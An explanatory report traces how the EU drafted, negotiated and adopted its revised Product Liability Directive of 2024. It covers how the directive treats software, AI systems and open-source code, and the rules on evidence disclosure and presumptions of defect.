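# How the European Union passed its revised Product Liability Directive, 2022–2024

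## From the 1985 law to publication in November 2024

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, is the European Union's law on compensation for harm from defective products. It replaces Directive 85/374/EEC of 25 July 1985 and makes explicit that software, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems, is a product. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in September 2022. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, reached a deal on the text in December 2023. The directive appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 18 November 2024, and each member state must write its content into national law by 9 December 2026.

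### Liability without fault

Someone who sues over an injury usually has to show that the other side was careless. Under product liability without fault, a manufacturer must compensate people for harm caused by its defective product, no matter how careful the manufacturer was. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, an overview of the bill's history.

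*The Council adopts its negotiating mandate for a new EU law*, PubAffairs Bruxelles's reproduction of a Council press release, gives an overheating hair dryer and a leaking washing machine as examples of defective products. If the washing machine ruins a floor, its owner has to show that the machine lacked the safety people may expect, that the floor needs replacing, and that the water came from the defect and not from, say, a badly fitted hose. The manufacturer has some defences, but it cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful, for instance in inspecting the seals.

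The usual argument for liability without fault is that mass production inevitably turns out some dangerous items, even in a well-run factory. The manufacturer can spread the cost over its prices and insurance, while the person who buys one of those items cannot. The recitals, the numbered statements of purpose at the start of an EU law, describe liability without fault as the "sole means" of sharing that risk fairly, and this sentence remained almost unchanged through the negotiations. The institutions disagreed instead about how far the principle should extend.

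### Why the Commission wanted a new law

The Commission's reasons for revising the 1985 directive, which the European Parliament (2023) reprinted beside its own amendments, began with legal uncertainty about what counted as a product. This uncertainty arose from new technologies including AI, businesses that repair and resell goods, and global supply chains. Lawyers could argue, for example, about whether a navigation app was a product. Claimants also faced restrictions on what they could claim and had trouble gathering evidence, especially as products grew more complex. In addition, the Commission wanted to bring the rules into line with newer product safety legislation and recent judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. All this required so many changes that the Commission proposed to repeal the directive and replace it with a new one.

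Parliament later accepted most of this assessment but wanted to describe the old law more favourably. Its committees added a statement that the 1985 directive "has been an effective and important instrument", which is in the final text.

The Commission published its proposal on 28 September 2022. (EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2022/0302/COD*, the official log of the bill's steps, gives 29 September.) Under the draft, software would count as a product whether it ran on a device or in the cloud. Digital manufacturing files, which hold the instructions for a 3D printer or computer-controlled lathe, would also count as products. A digital service that a product needs in order to work, such as the traffic data for a navigation system, would count as a component of that product if the manufacturer controlled it. Manufacturers would also be liable for missing software updates and for cybersecurity weaknesses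 they failed to address.

Under the draft, a business that substantially modified a product and put it back on the market would also be liable as its manufacturer. If the manufacturer was outside the EU, the claimant could turn to the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative or, as a last resort, the fulfilment service provider, the company that stores, packs and dispatches the goods. The Commission also wanted to ease the burden of proof in some cases and to let people claim for psychological harm and lost data.

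Two features of the proposal shaped the bargaining that followed. First, the Commission aimed at full harmonisation, so member states could not keep stricter or laxer rules within the directive's scope. A government that disliked a provision therefore had to change it during the negotiations or accept it, except where the text left a choice open. Second, the proposal was accompanied by the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal on fault-based claims for harm caused through AI. The Commission's draft recitals referred to it. Parliament's committees deleted the reference and the Council kept it, but it does not appear in the final directive.

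### The Council's mandate of June 2023

The bill went through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Commission makes a proposal, Parliament and the Council each work out the changes they want, and both must approve the same text before it can become law. In 1985, the Council had legislated alone after asking Parliament for an opinion. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other interest groups, gave its opinion on the new bill in January 2023 and supported including AI in a regime of liability without fault.

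In the Council, a civil law working party of national officials handled the draft and sent the result to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, which prepares the Council's decisions. Sweden chaired the talks among the governments in the first half of 2023, when it held the rotating presidency.

The member states settled their position on 14 June 2023, though sources give it different names. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on Directive on liability for defective products*, an entry in an online tracker of digital legislation, calls it a "general approach", while Parliament's overview calls it a "common position". The primary document, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is subtitled "Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament". It records that Coreper confirmed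 an agreement "reached at technical level" and agreed that talks with Parliament could start on that basis.

A general approach is a political agreement that ministers reach at a Council meeting while Parliament is still working on its own position. A negotiating mandate like the one of June 2023 needs only the ambassadors' approval. The difference matters little for the talks, since both give the presidency a text to negotiate from without committing the Council to a final vote. But it matters for tracing who approved what, because the ambassadors approved the June text and the ministers did not formally decide on the law until sixteen months later.

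Gunnar Strömmer, the Swedish justice minister, said the mandate offered more protection for consumers and "a stable legal framework for companies". Much of the mandate consisted of clarifications, but the governments also lengthened the deadline for claims over injuries that are slow to emerge.

### Parliament's two committees

A bill in Parliament normally goes to one lead committee, which appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's amendments and later leads the negotiations. Because this bill concerned both consumer policy and civil law, Parliament used its joint committee procedure, in which two committees deliberate and vote together and produce a single report. The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) appointed Vlad-Marius Botoş, a Romanian member of the liberal Renew group, as its rapporteur. The Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) appointed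 Pascal Arimont, a Belgian member of the centre-right European People's Party.

According to Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position*, Arimont described the aim as "striking the right balance" between a law that works for victims and the legal certainty that businesses deserve in a fast-changing market. Botoş stressed that the text contained the key elements that mattered to the various political groups. These remarks contain little about the disputes over detail, but they are consistent with how the two men brought the report to a vote, with seven compromise amendments that the committees adopted.

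The joint meeting of 9 October 2023 lasted ten minutes. According to the European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2023), the Finnish version of the minutes, the members adopted the report by 33 votes to 2, with no abstentions. The majority ranged from The Left to the nationalist Identity and Democracy group. Eugen Jurzyca, of the European Conservatives and Reformists, and Miroslav Radačovský, who belonged to no political group, voted against.

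A second vote, on opening negotiations with the Council, went 27 to 0. The minutes record the vote as unanimous, which is correct for the votes cast. This does not show that opposition had ended, because eight members who took part in the first vote, including both opponents, do not appear in the second.

The second vote allowed the committees to negotiate on the basis of their own report, before the full Parliament had taken a position on the law. On 16 October 2023, the plenary confirmed the decision to negotiate, and the negotiators could begin.

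### From the trilogues to the plenary vote

In a trilogue, Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate a bill behind closed doors. They work from a table with four columns for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's amendments, the Council's mandate and any wording they agree on. One such table, from October 2023, is the best evidence of what each institution wanted at the outset.

The first trilogue on the bill took place on 23 October 2023. Spain now held the presidency and spoke for the governments. The second, on 14 December, ended in a provisional agreement, which Botoş called "long overdue", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on product liability*.

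Two meetings in under eight weeks is quick for a law that replaces a regime nearly forty years old. A likely reason is that the two mandates already had much in common. Both sides accepted software as a product, wanted to add raw materials to the definition, and accepted some compensation for lost data. The remaining disputes were narrower, such as how to treat small software developers, what help claimants should get with evidence, and how long the deadlines should be.

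A provisional agreement isn't binding until the negotiators' institutions accept it. On 24 January 2024, the ambassadors in Coreper confirmed the compromise text of 14 December and authorised the presidency to send Parliament the "habitual offer letter", according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). In the letter, the Council undertook to approve Parliament's position if Parliament adopted the agreed text. This assurance, given before Parliament votes, lets a bill finish at first reading and avoid a possible second round.

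The two committees approved the deal on 22 February 2024 by 40 votes to 2, as Agence Europe reported in *Product liability, MEPs give green light to European Parliament/EU Council agreement* (2024). The agency expected the plenary vote in April, but Parliament adopted the text on 12 March by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024).

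### Seven months between the votes

The Council did not adopt the directive until October. The delay came from the European election calendar and the need to produce the law in 24 equally authentic languages, not from second thoughts about the deal.

Before a law takes effect, lawyer-linguists check every language version to make sure that the terms are precise and the versions match. Ideally they finish before Parliament votes. In the spring of 2024 there was no time for that, because the parliamentary term was about to end and elections were due in June. Parliament therefore used the corrigendum procedure, in which the outgoing members voted on the unrevised text and the newly elected Parliament later approved a corrected version. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an information note of 24 September, Parliament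 adopted the text on 12 March "without legal linguistic revision" and approved the corrigendum on 17 September, after the lawyer-linguists had finished their work.

Between the January and September versions, the lawyer-linguists renumbered the recitals, so that the provisional 13a on open-source components became recital 15, and tidied the grammar throughout. They also completed the reference to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. The January text referred to the act in square brackets and without a number because it was not yet law. It had become law by September, so the later version cites it as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

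Coreper cleared the corrected text on 2 October 2024, and the ministers of justice and home affairs took it up at their meeting in Luxembourg on 10 and 11 October. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024) show that they adopted the directive on Thursday 10 October. It was the first legislative item on a list of "A" items, which Coreper has already agreed and ministers normally pass without discussion. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024) is also dated 10 October. EUR-Lex lists the adoption under both days, probably because the meeting lasted two days, since the document attached to the entry for the 11th is the agenda for both.

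The minutes record no votes against the directive and no abstentions. This suggests there were none, because the minutes do record Sweden's vote against another law on the same list, a directive on the protection of designs. A single member state could not have blocked the bill anyway, because the Council passes such laws by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

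In a statement for the record, Estonia supported the directive's aim but objected to its rules on the disclosure of evidence, which in its view would leave claimants in product cases worse off than in other Estonian lawsuits. It also raised a concern about the directive's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which concerns the internal market. Rules on civil court proceedings usually rest on Article 81, under which, Estonia wrote, lawmakers take great care not to interfere with national procedure. It wanted them to take the same care under Article 114. The statement did not change the text, but it is the clearest sign in the Council's papers that not every government was content with the directive, although none voted against it.

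### Signature, publication and national law

The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the directive on 23 October 2024. Its official title uses that date because a law under the ordinary procedure counts as adopted only once the presidents and secretaries-general of both institutions have signed it, as a footnote in the Council of the EU's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2025) explains. It is also defensible to date the adoption to 10 October, when the Council took its decision.

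The directive was published on 18 November 2024 and entered into force twenty days later, on 8 December, according to the summary of the final act in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Entry into force began the period for member states to transpose the directive into national law. It did not immediately change claimants' rights, because the new rules apply only to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 2026 onwards. Earlier products stay under the old rules.

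The deadline for national laws is 9 December 2026. Less than four months before it, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 member states, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed their laws and that five states had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October 2026, while Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, as Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) left the deadline unchanged but moved the cut-off for products by one day, from "after 9 December 2026" to "after 8 December 2026", so that the new rules also cover products that go on sale on 9 December.

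## Software, AI and small developers

The four-column table in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023) shows that all three institutions' definitions of a product included software when the negotiators first met. But the institutions disagreed about which software to exclude and who should pay when several businesses contributed to a faulty product. They also had to decide how long a manufacturer remains responsible for software after selling it.

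### Where the definition stops

Members of Parliament's committees had been more divided. Maria Manuel Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese Socialist, tabled an amendment to cover all software, however people obtain it. Eugen Jurzyca, one of the two members who later voted against the committees' report, wanted to exclude standalone software and innovative software. His amendment could have excluded a phone app that miscalculated insulin doses while still covering the same code inside an insulin pump. Courts would also have had to decide which software was innovative. The committees' report took the broader view and applied the law to software "irrespective of the mode of supply".

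Parliament and the Council both added software as a service, which customers use over the internet without installing it. Both also kept the Commission's rule that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

Source code, the text that programmers write, is not a product in any version of the directive, because the Commission regarded it as "pure information". The Council extended this reasoning to the content of digital files, such as e-books, and the final directive uses its wording. Someone harmed by a dangerous recipe in an e-book therefore has no claim under the directive, but someone harmed by a program that makes a smart oven overheat may have one.

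Parliament also wanted to help developers whose harmless software ends up in a riskier product, such as a life-sustaining medical device, by requiring courts to consider what the developer originally intended the software for. The negotiators dropped this idea. These developers can still use a defence that was in all three texts if they prove that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from its manufacturer's instructions.

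### A ten-person firm and a carmaker

Parliament's most ambitious change for the software industry was an exemption for small developers. A ten-person firm, for example, might write braking software for a carmaker, and a bug in it could make the brakes fail and leave the driver with a broken leg.

Under the Commission's proposal and the Council's mandate, the driver could claim the full amount from either company. If the carmaker paid, it could try to recover the money from the software firm under national law, and a single bad accident could bankrupt a firm of that size.

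Parliament would have exempted the software firm if it was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market and another business was liable for the damage. EU rules define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The firm in the example would probably qualify unless it belonged to a larger group, because Parliament also counted partner and linked companies. The driver would have had to claim from the carmaker. Under Parliament's text, the carmaker could reclaim what it had paid (a right of recourse) only from other liable businesses, which would not have included the exempt firm.

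If the carmaker went bankrupt, this exemption could have left the driver with a worthless claim against the carmaker and no claim against the firm that wrote the faulty code. Parliament required another business to be liable, but did not require that business to be able to pay. Its text allowed member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but did not oblige them to.

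The Council's mandate contained no exemption for small developers. Under the compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a small firm that supplies software for a car remains liable to the driver, but the carmaker can agree by contract not to seek recourse against the firm.

| Text | Can the driver claim from the software firm? | Can the carmaker reclaim its payment from the firm? |
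|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal and Council's mandate | Yes | Yes, as far as national law allows |
| Parliament's report | No, if the carmaker is liable | Not under the directive |
| Compromise text | Yes | Yes, as far as national law allows, unless it has waived this right |

The compromise is much closer to the Council's position than to Parliament's. A carmaker has little reason to waive its rights for a supplier it could easily replace, so the waiver will be most useful to small firms whose products are hard to replace. A firm that obtains a waiver still needs insurance, because the driver can sue it directly. According to the recitals, businesses in some member states already used such agreements, so the new rule mainly assures small developers elsewhere that a waiver will be valid.

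None of the versions helps a small developer that sells its own app directly to the public. Even Parliament's exemption applied only if another business was liable, and with direct sales there may be no such business.

### Free and open-source software

Developers of free and open-source software publish their source code and let anyone use, change and share it. Many are volunteers, and much commercial software contains their work. All three institutions wanted to protect them, but they set different limits on that protection.

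The Commission excluded open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". It put this exclusion in a recital, which guides courts but does not create a rule by itself. The law would apply if the supplier charged a price or took users' personal data for any purpose beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability (its ability to work with other software).

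Parliament moved the exclusion for open-source software into the articles and broadened it. Under its text, the directive would not apply to such software unless it was supplied in exchange for a price, or for personal data used for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The Council left the exclusion in the recitals and kept the Commission's test of commercial activity, reasoning that people who supply software outside such an activity do not place it on the market.

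The compromise excludes open-source software in an article, as Parliament wanted, but only if its development or supply is non-commercial, which was the Council's test. This matters for a company that gives away a program, collects no data and earns its money by selling technical support. Parliament's article would have excluded the program, although one of Parliament's recitals treated some kinds of "monetisation" as a sign of commercial activity. Under the final wording, a court has to decide whether the company supplied the program commercially, and the fact that the program is free does not settle the question.

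Under the recitals, contributing to open-source software or posting it in a public repository does not count as making it available on the market, unless this is part of a commercial activity. Non-profit organisations are normally outside the law too, with the same exception.

A company that builds free code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. For example, a thermostat maker might use a volunteer's program to control a heater. If a bug in the program starts a fire, the victim can claim from the thermostat maker but not from the volunteer. Parliament and the Council had both proposed this rule. It gives companies a reason to check the free code they use, since they cannot pass the liability back to the developers who wrote it.

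### Responsibility after the sale

Manufacturers have traditionally been able to defend themselves by showing that a product was probably safe when it left their hands. This defence makes sense for a ladder that rusts in someone's garden, but less for a product that its maker can alter over the internet years later. The directive therefore removes the defence if the defect comes from software, a related digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided that the cause was within the "manufacturer's control".

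The definition of control therefore mattered. In the Commission's draft, a manufacturer had control when it authorised someone else to add a component, supply an update or modify the product. Parliament's version also covered a manufacturer doing these things itself, but required any authorisation of others to be explicit. The Council added that a manufacturer also has control if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through another company. The final directive uses the Council's definition.

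The difference matters if a company stops updating a connected heater after three years, although its servers could still send updates, and a hacker then uses a security flaw to overheat the heater and start a fire. In Parliament's recitals, control after the sale depended on whether the manufacturer "decides to supply" updates, so the company might have argued that it had given up control. Under the Council's definition, it keeps control as long as it can send updates. If the lack of an update made the heater unsafe, the company cannot defend itself by showing that the heater was safe when sold. The hacker's role does not reduce the company's liability to the victim either.

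Parliament had also tried to end manufacturers' responsibility for updates after the product's "reasonably expected lifespan". The compromise removed that limit and made expected lifespan one of the factors courts consider when deciding how safe a product should be. Manufacturers therefore have no fixed date after which they can end support without risking liability, although the general time limits on claims still apply.

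The recitals add that the directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates". A customer cannot use it to demand an update, and a company is not liable merely because it stops issuing them. It is liable if the lack of an update makes the product defective and someone suffers damage as a result. If the owner carelessly ignored an available update that would have prevented the damage, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. Parliament had wanted this rule about updates in an article, but it ended up in a recital.

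Manufacturers won a narrower rule on liability for other companies' products. Under the Commission's recitals, a manufacturer could be treated as controlling a digital service merely because it recommended it. Under the final recitals, neither recommending a service nor making it technically possible to connect other products is enough by itself. But if a manufacturer presents a television as including a video app, it shares liability for defects in the app, even if the customer has to download it from another company's website.

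### AI that keeps learning

Some AI systems change after they are sold, even without an update. A robot lawnmower, for example, might learn from its surroundings to cut too close to people's feet. Its manufacturer could argue that it neither programmed nor foresaw this behaviour.

The directive requires courts deciding whether a product is defective to take into account the effect of any ability it has to keep learning or acquire new features. A recital that began in the Council's mandate adds that a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. It is therefore a poor defence for a manufacturer to argue only that it didn't expect the behaviour, though it may still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

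Learning can also change an AI system so much that the law treats it as a new product. This happens mainly when safety legislation for that type of product classes the change as substantial. If that legislation sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. The law then treats the changed system as reaching the market when the change occurs, and a new expiry period begins.

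This could give victims more time to claim, but it may be hard to apply. A software update has a date and a version number, whereas a system that learns continuously may cross the threshold gradually over several months. The recitals do not explain how to determine when it became a different product. A court would probably need the manufacturer's records, and the victim would still have to prove the defect, which is also difficult with AI systems.

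### The technology industry's objections

Technology companies and their trade associations objected that liability without fault, a rule designed for physical goods, suits software badly. Most software contains bugs, and customers run it on equipment that its developers have never seen. The industry also warned that legal and insurance costs would discourage innovation, especially by small firms.

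The directive is less severe on bugs than the objection implies. A bug makes software defective only if the software lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the developer is liable only if the defect causes certain kinds of damage. If an app crashes and a shop loses a day's sales, the developer is not liable under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial losses. Releasing an update to fix a mistake also does not by itself show that the earlier version was defective.

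The objection about innovation is harder to settle because the new rules have not begun to apply. The Commission argued that clearer rules would encourage people to adopt new technologies, because victims would have the same protection whatever the technology. Parliament shared some of the industry's concern and wanted the recitals to mention "disproportionate costs and risks" for small businesses and start-ups. In the final version, legislators instead promised all businesses legal certainty and a level playing field. Parliament also wanted the Commission to examine the costs to businesses and the availability of insurance in its later reviews.

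### When the manufacturer is outside the EU

A manufacturer outside the EU is liable on the same terms as one inside it, but suing it may be slow or pointless. The final directive therefore keeps the Commission's proposal to let claimants sue the importer, the authorised representative or, if neither exists in the EU, the fulfilment service provider.

Distributors, such as shops, are liable only as a last resort. If the victim cannot identify any of these businesses in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one or its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace, but only if an average consumer would believe that the product came from the marketplace itself or from a trader under its control.

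This order works better for parcels than for downloads. A developer outside the EU who sells an app online does not need a fulfilment service provider, and the app may not have an importer or EU representative either. Unless the app store meets the conditions for platform liability, the victim may have to pursue the developer abroad.

### The missing AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants by setting common rules on evidence and the burden of proof. The Commission's draft of the product liability law mentioned that directive in a recital on other kinds of claim and in the article on the law's scope.

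The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), contains neither reference to the AI Liability Directive. The recital now gives other examples, such as claims under a warranty, and the article refers only to "national rules implementing Union law". Lawyer-linguists do not make changes of substance, so the deletion must date from the compromise of December 2023. The deletion had little legal effect, because the general wording would have covered the AI Liability Directive if it had become law, but it meant that the new law no longer referred to a bill that might fail.

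In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it formally did so later that year. The withdrawal matters most for harm that the revised Product Liability Directive does not cover. If an AI system rejects someone's job application because of their ethnicity, for example, the revised directive gives them no claim, because discrimination alone does not trigger product liability. They have to rely on other laws, without the help with evidence that the AI Liability Directive was meant to provide.

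## What an injured person must prove

Under the revised directive, as under the 1985 directive, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. According to the recitals, this burden is a fair counterweight to liability without fault. The Commission, Parliament and the Council agreed on the exact wording of this rule, but disagreed about how much help claimants should get when a product is too complicated for them to prove their case.

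### How safe a product has to be

A product is defective under the directive only if it is unsafe. The directive gives no claim to the owner of a hearing aid that merely makes speech sound tinny.

The Commission's draft and the Council's mandate measured safety by what "the public at large is entitled to expect", as the Council of the EU's four-column table shows. Parliament preferred the expectations of "an average person". It also wanted a product to count as defective if it lacked the safety that EU or national law requires, whatever people expected.

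Under the final text, which the Council of the EU (2024) adopted, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The 1985 directive also used the words "a person". The recitals equate these expectations with those of the public at large, so the Commission and the Council kept the substance of their test.

The choice between "the public at large" and "an average person" would probably have changed the outcome of few cases, because neither phrase depends on what the claimant personally expected. Parliament's reference to legal requirements matters more. A hospital pump is now defective if its electrical insulation falls short of the legal standard, even though few patients have any view on the insulation.

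When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product and who was meant to use it. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the ordinary behaviour of children. The Council added a rule for products meant to prevent damage, so a smoke alarm's failure to sound during a fire counts towards finding it defective.

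A recall is also relevant, but it does not by itself create a presumption that the product was defective. Parliament wanted to limit this rule to voluntary measures, which would have let claimants argue that an official recall did create such a presumption.

### Getting evidence from the other side

The manufacturer usually holds the design files, test results and operating logs that a claimant needs. To obtain them, the claimant must first give the court enough facts and evidence to support the "plausibility" of the claim. Hospital records and a doctor's opinion that a device could have caused the injury might be enough, but suspicion alone would not.

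The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence it has. The Commission's and Parliament's versions gave courts the power to order disclosure, but the final text follows the Council's and makes disclosure a duty of the defendant. The defendant may also have to create documents by compiling or sorting existing evidence. Parliament wanted businesses to present everything in an easily understandable form. Under the compromise, a court can require this if the cost and effort are proportionate, so a claimant might not have to interpret months of raw log data.

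Businesses feared something like American discovery, in which each side can demand large quantities of documents from the other. In May 2023, a joint industry statement published by the retail trade association EuroCommerce (2023) warned against "a widespread culture of 'discovery'" and called for strict limits. The directive restricts disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and its recitals rule out non-specific searches for irrelevant information. National law still determines how specific a request must be, so practice may differ between countries.

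A court can order a business to disclose trade secrets, but must weigh them when it decides whether disclosure is proportionate. It can then protect whatever the business has to hand over, for example by allowing only a few people to see a document or attend a hearing, or by releasing a redacted version. These protections can continue after the case ends.

Parliament's main success on disclosure was to give defendants a right to evidence from claimants as well, which neither the Commission nor the Council had proposed. Under the final text, a defendant that shows why it needs evidence to counter the claim can obtain it, subject to national law. For example, a device maker might ask for the patient's earlier medical records.

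Refusing to disclose evidence still has unequal consequences. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The directive contains no equivalent presumption against a claimant and leaves other penalties to national law.

### When the court presumes a defect or its effect

A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the court must accept unless the defendant disproves it. Apart from a failure to disclose evidence, two things lead the court to presume that a product is defective.

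One ground for presuming a product defective is that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Such breaches include selling a product without a legally required means of recording its operation, which could help claimants harmed by an AI system that left no trace of what it did. The presumption overlaps with Parliament's addition to the definition of a defect, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. The manufacturer may therefore have little to dispute except the breach itself.

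An obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in someone's hand, also creates a presumption that the product is defective. The Commission limited this presumption to "normal use" and Parliament to use as the manufacturer intended, though both also applied it under "ordinary circumstances". The final text uses the Council's broader phrase, "reasonably foreseeable use". If a kitchen chair collapses under someone who is standing on it to change a light bulb, the manufacturer will find it hard to avoid the presumption by arguing that the chair was meant only for sitting.

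If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Under the recitals, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. For example, if a model of battery has a fault that makes it overheat, an owner with burns need not prove exactly how the heat burned them.

Parliament also wanted courts to presume causation when a product belonged to the same production series as one already proven defective, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted at the time. The negotiators dropped this. However, a recital in all three versions, written with life-sustaining medical devices in mind, lets a court rely on a product's production series to find it defective. A patient with a pacemaker from a faulty batch may therefore not have to prove that their own pacemaker is faulty, but they still have to connect the fault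 to their injury.

### "Likely" or "possible"

None of these rules helps much if the manufacturer has disclosed its files, complied with safety requirements and sold a product that did not obviously malfunction. The claimant may suspect that an AI system made a dangerous decision but be unable to show why. All three institutions wanted a further presumption for such cases but set different conditions.

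The Commission required the claimant to face "excessive difficulties" due to technical or scientific complexity, and to demonstrate that the product contributed to the damage and that it was likely that the product was defective, that its defectiveness caused the damage, or both. Parliament replaced "likely" with "possible" and applied the same low standard to the product's contribution. The Council kept "likely" but removed the separate requirement to show contribution. It also changed "due to" complexity to "in particular due to", so other obstacles can count, perhaps including the destruction of the product in the accident.

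The compromise text from the Council of the EU follows the Council's mandate on all these points. It adds Parliament's condition, in the article itself, that the difficulties must persist "despite the disclosure of evidence". The final rule is therefore more favourable to claimants than the Commission's proposal, even though both use the word "likely".

In the memorandum accompanying its proposal, the Commission ruled out a full reversal of the burden of proof, which would have required a manufacturer to prove that its product was safe as soon as someone showed that they had suffered harm. AmCham EU, an American business lobby, quotes the memorandum in its comment *Product Liability Directive*. In March 2023 Commission officials defended the decision before Parliament, where the Socialists and the Greens wanted a reversal, according to Table.Media's *Product liability* (2023).

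Parliament's "possible" standard would not have formally reversed the burden of proof, but it could have come close in practice. A claimant has to present a plausible claim before the manufacturer must disclose anything, and a plausible claim is at least a possible one. Under Parliament's text, a claimant who had done enough to see the manufacturer's files would therefore usually have qualified for the presumption without relying on them, provided the court accepted that proof was excessively difficult.

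The negotiators met in private, so this can only partly explain why "likely" survived. Two of the three institutions already supported the word, which also helped. The final recitals describe the rule as a way of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof", a phrase that Parliament had deleted and the Council had kept.

"Likely" is meant to be easier to satisfy than the usual standard in national courts, which, according to the recitals, "often calls for a high degree of probability". The directive does not define the word further. Irish civil courts already decide cases on what is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little there unless judges read "likely" as a lower standard.

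Under the recitals, a claimant must give arguments for why proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove the difficulty. In a case about an AI system, they need not explain the system's specific characteristics or how those characteristics make the causal link harder to establish. Without this rule, a claimant might have had to understand the system in detail to show that proof was too difficult. They must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the defendant can contest every element of the claim.

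### One patient under each text

Suppose a hospital uses a pump with machine-learning software to set a patient's dose of sedative. During the night she stops breathing and suffers brain damage. She blames the software, while the manufacturer blames an undiagnosed lung disease. The pump gave a high dose that some doctors would have defended, and her experts cannot work out from the logs why the software chose it. The rule on obvious malfunctions might have settled the matter if the pump had emptied its whole reservoir at once.

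The directive contains no percentages, so these figures are only illustrative. Assume that the national court normally requires a probability of 90 per cent, that "likely" means more than 50 per cent and "possible" at least 10 per cent. Assume also that the court accepts that the injured person faces excessive difficulties.

| What the experts conclude (illustrative) | Commission's proposal | Parliament's report | Council's mandate and final directive |
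|---|---|---|---|
| The dose certainly contributed to the injury; 60% chance that a defect explains the dose | Presumption | Presumption | Presumption |
| The dose certainly contributed; 30% chance of a defect | No presumption | Presumption | No presumption |
| 60% chance that the dose contributed; 60% chance of a defect | No presumption | Presumption | Unclear |

In the first row, the patient would lose under the ordinary standard of 90 per cent, so the presumption makes a difference. The second row shows what claimants lost when the negotiators rejected "possible".

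In the last row, the Commission's proposal would not help her because she cannot demonstrate that the pump contributed to her injury. The final directive has no such requirement. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that a defect in the pump caused her injury is 60 per cent of 60 per cent, or 36 per cent. A court could presume both the defect and the causal link if it considered them separately, but would refuse if it asked whether a defect probably caused the injury. The directive allows courts to presume both, but does not specify how to combine the probabilities.

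Even with a presumption, she could lose. The manufacturer could prove that the dose was appropriate or that the lung disease alone was responsible, or it could try the development risk defence. But if its own engineers cannot explain the software's decision either, it may struggle to disprove a defect.

### The medical technology industry's objections

Makers of medical devices opposed the change before the Commission published its proposal. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2022), argued in a position paper that any further easing of the burden of proof would "fundamentally disrupt" the existing system. The association described a Court of Justice ruling under which serious, specific and consistent evidence can show that a vaccine was defective and caused a disease, even without a scientific consensus. The ruling suggests that the old law already gave claimants some help in difficult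 cases. But the ruling only allowed judges to infer a defect or causal link from such evidence, whereas the new directive requires them to presume one once the claimant meets the conditions.

Five days after the deal, MedTech Europe's *Statement on the political agreement on the revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2023) complained of a "reversal of the burden of proof" without meaningful safeguards. It predicted more claims, higher insurance costs and less innovation. It also objected that the recital on complex cases singled out medical devices, which could lead courts to presume a defect and a causal link "for all medical devices".

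The directive gives an "innovative medical device" as an example of a complex product, but courts must assess complexity case by case. A crutch would not count as complex merely because it is a medical device. Even for a complex device, the patient must show that a defect or causal link is likely.

Parliament had removed the example, and MedTech Europe asked legislators to do the same. But device makers were better off with the example and the standard of "likely" than they would have been with Parliament's whole text, which combined a stricter approach to complexity with the much lower standard of "possible".

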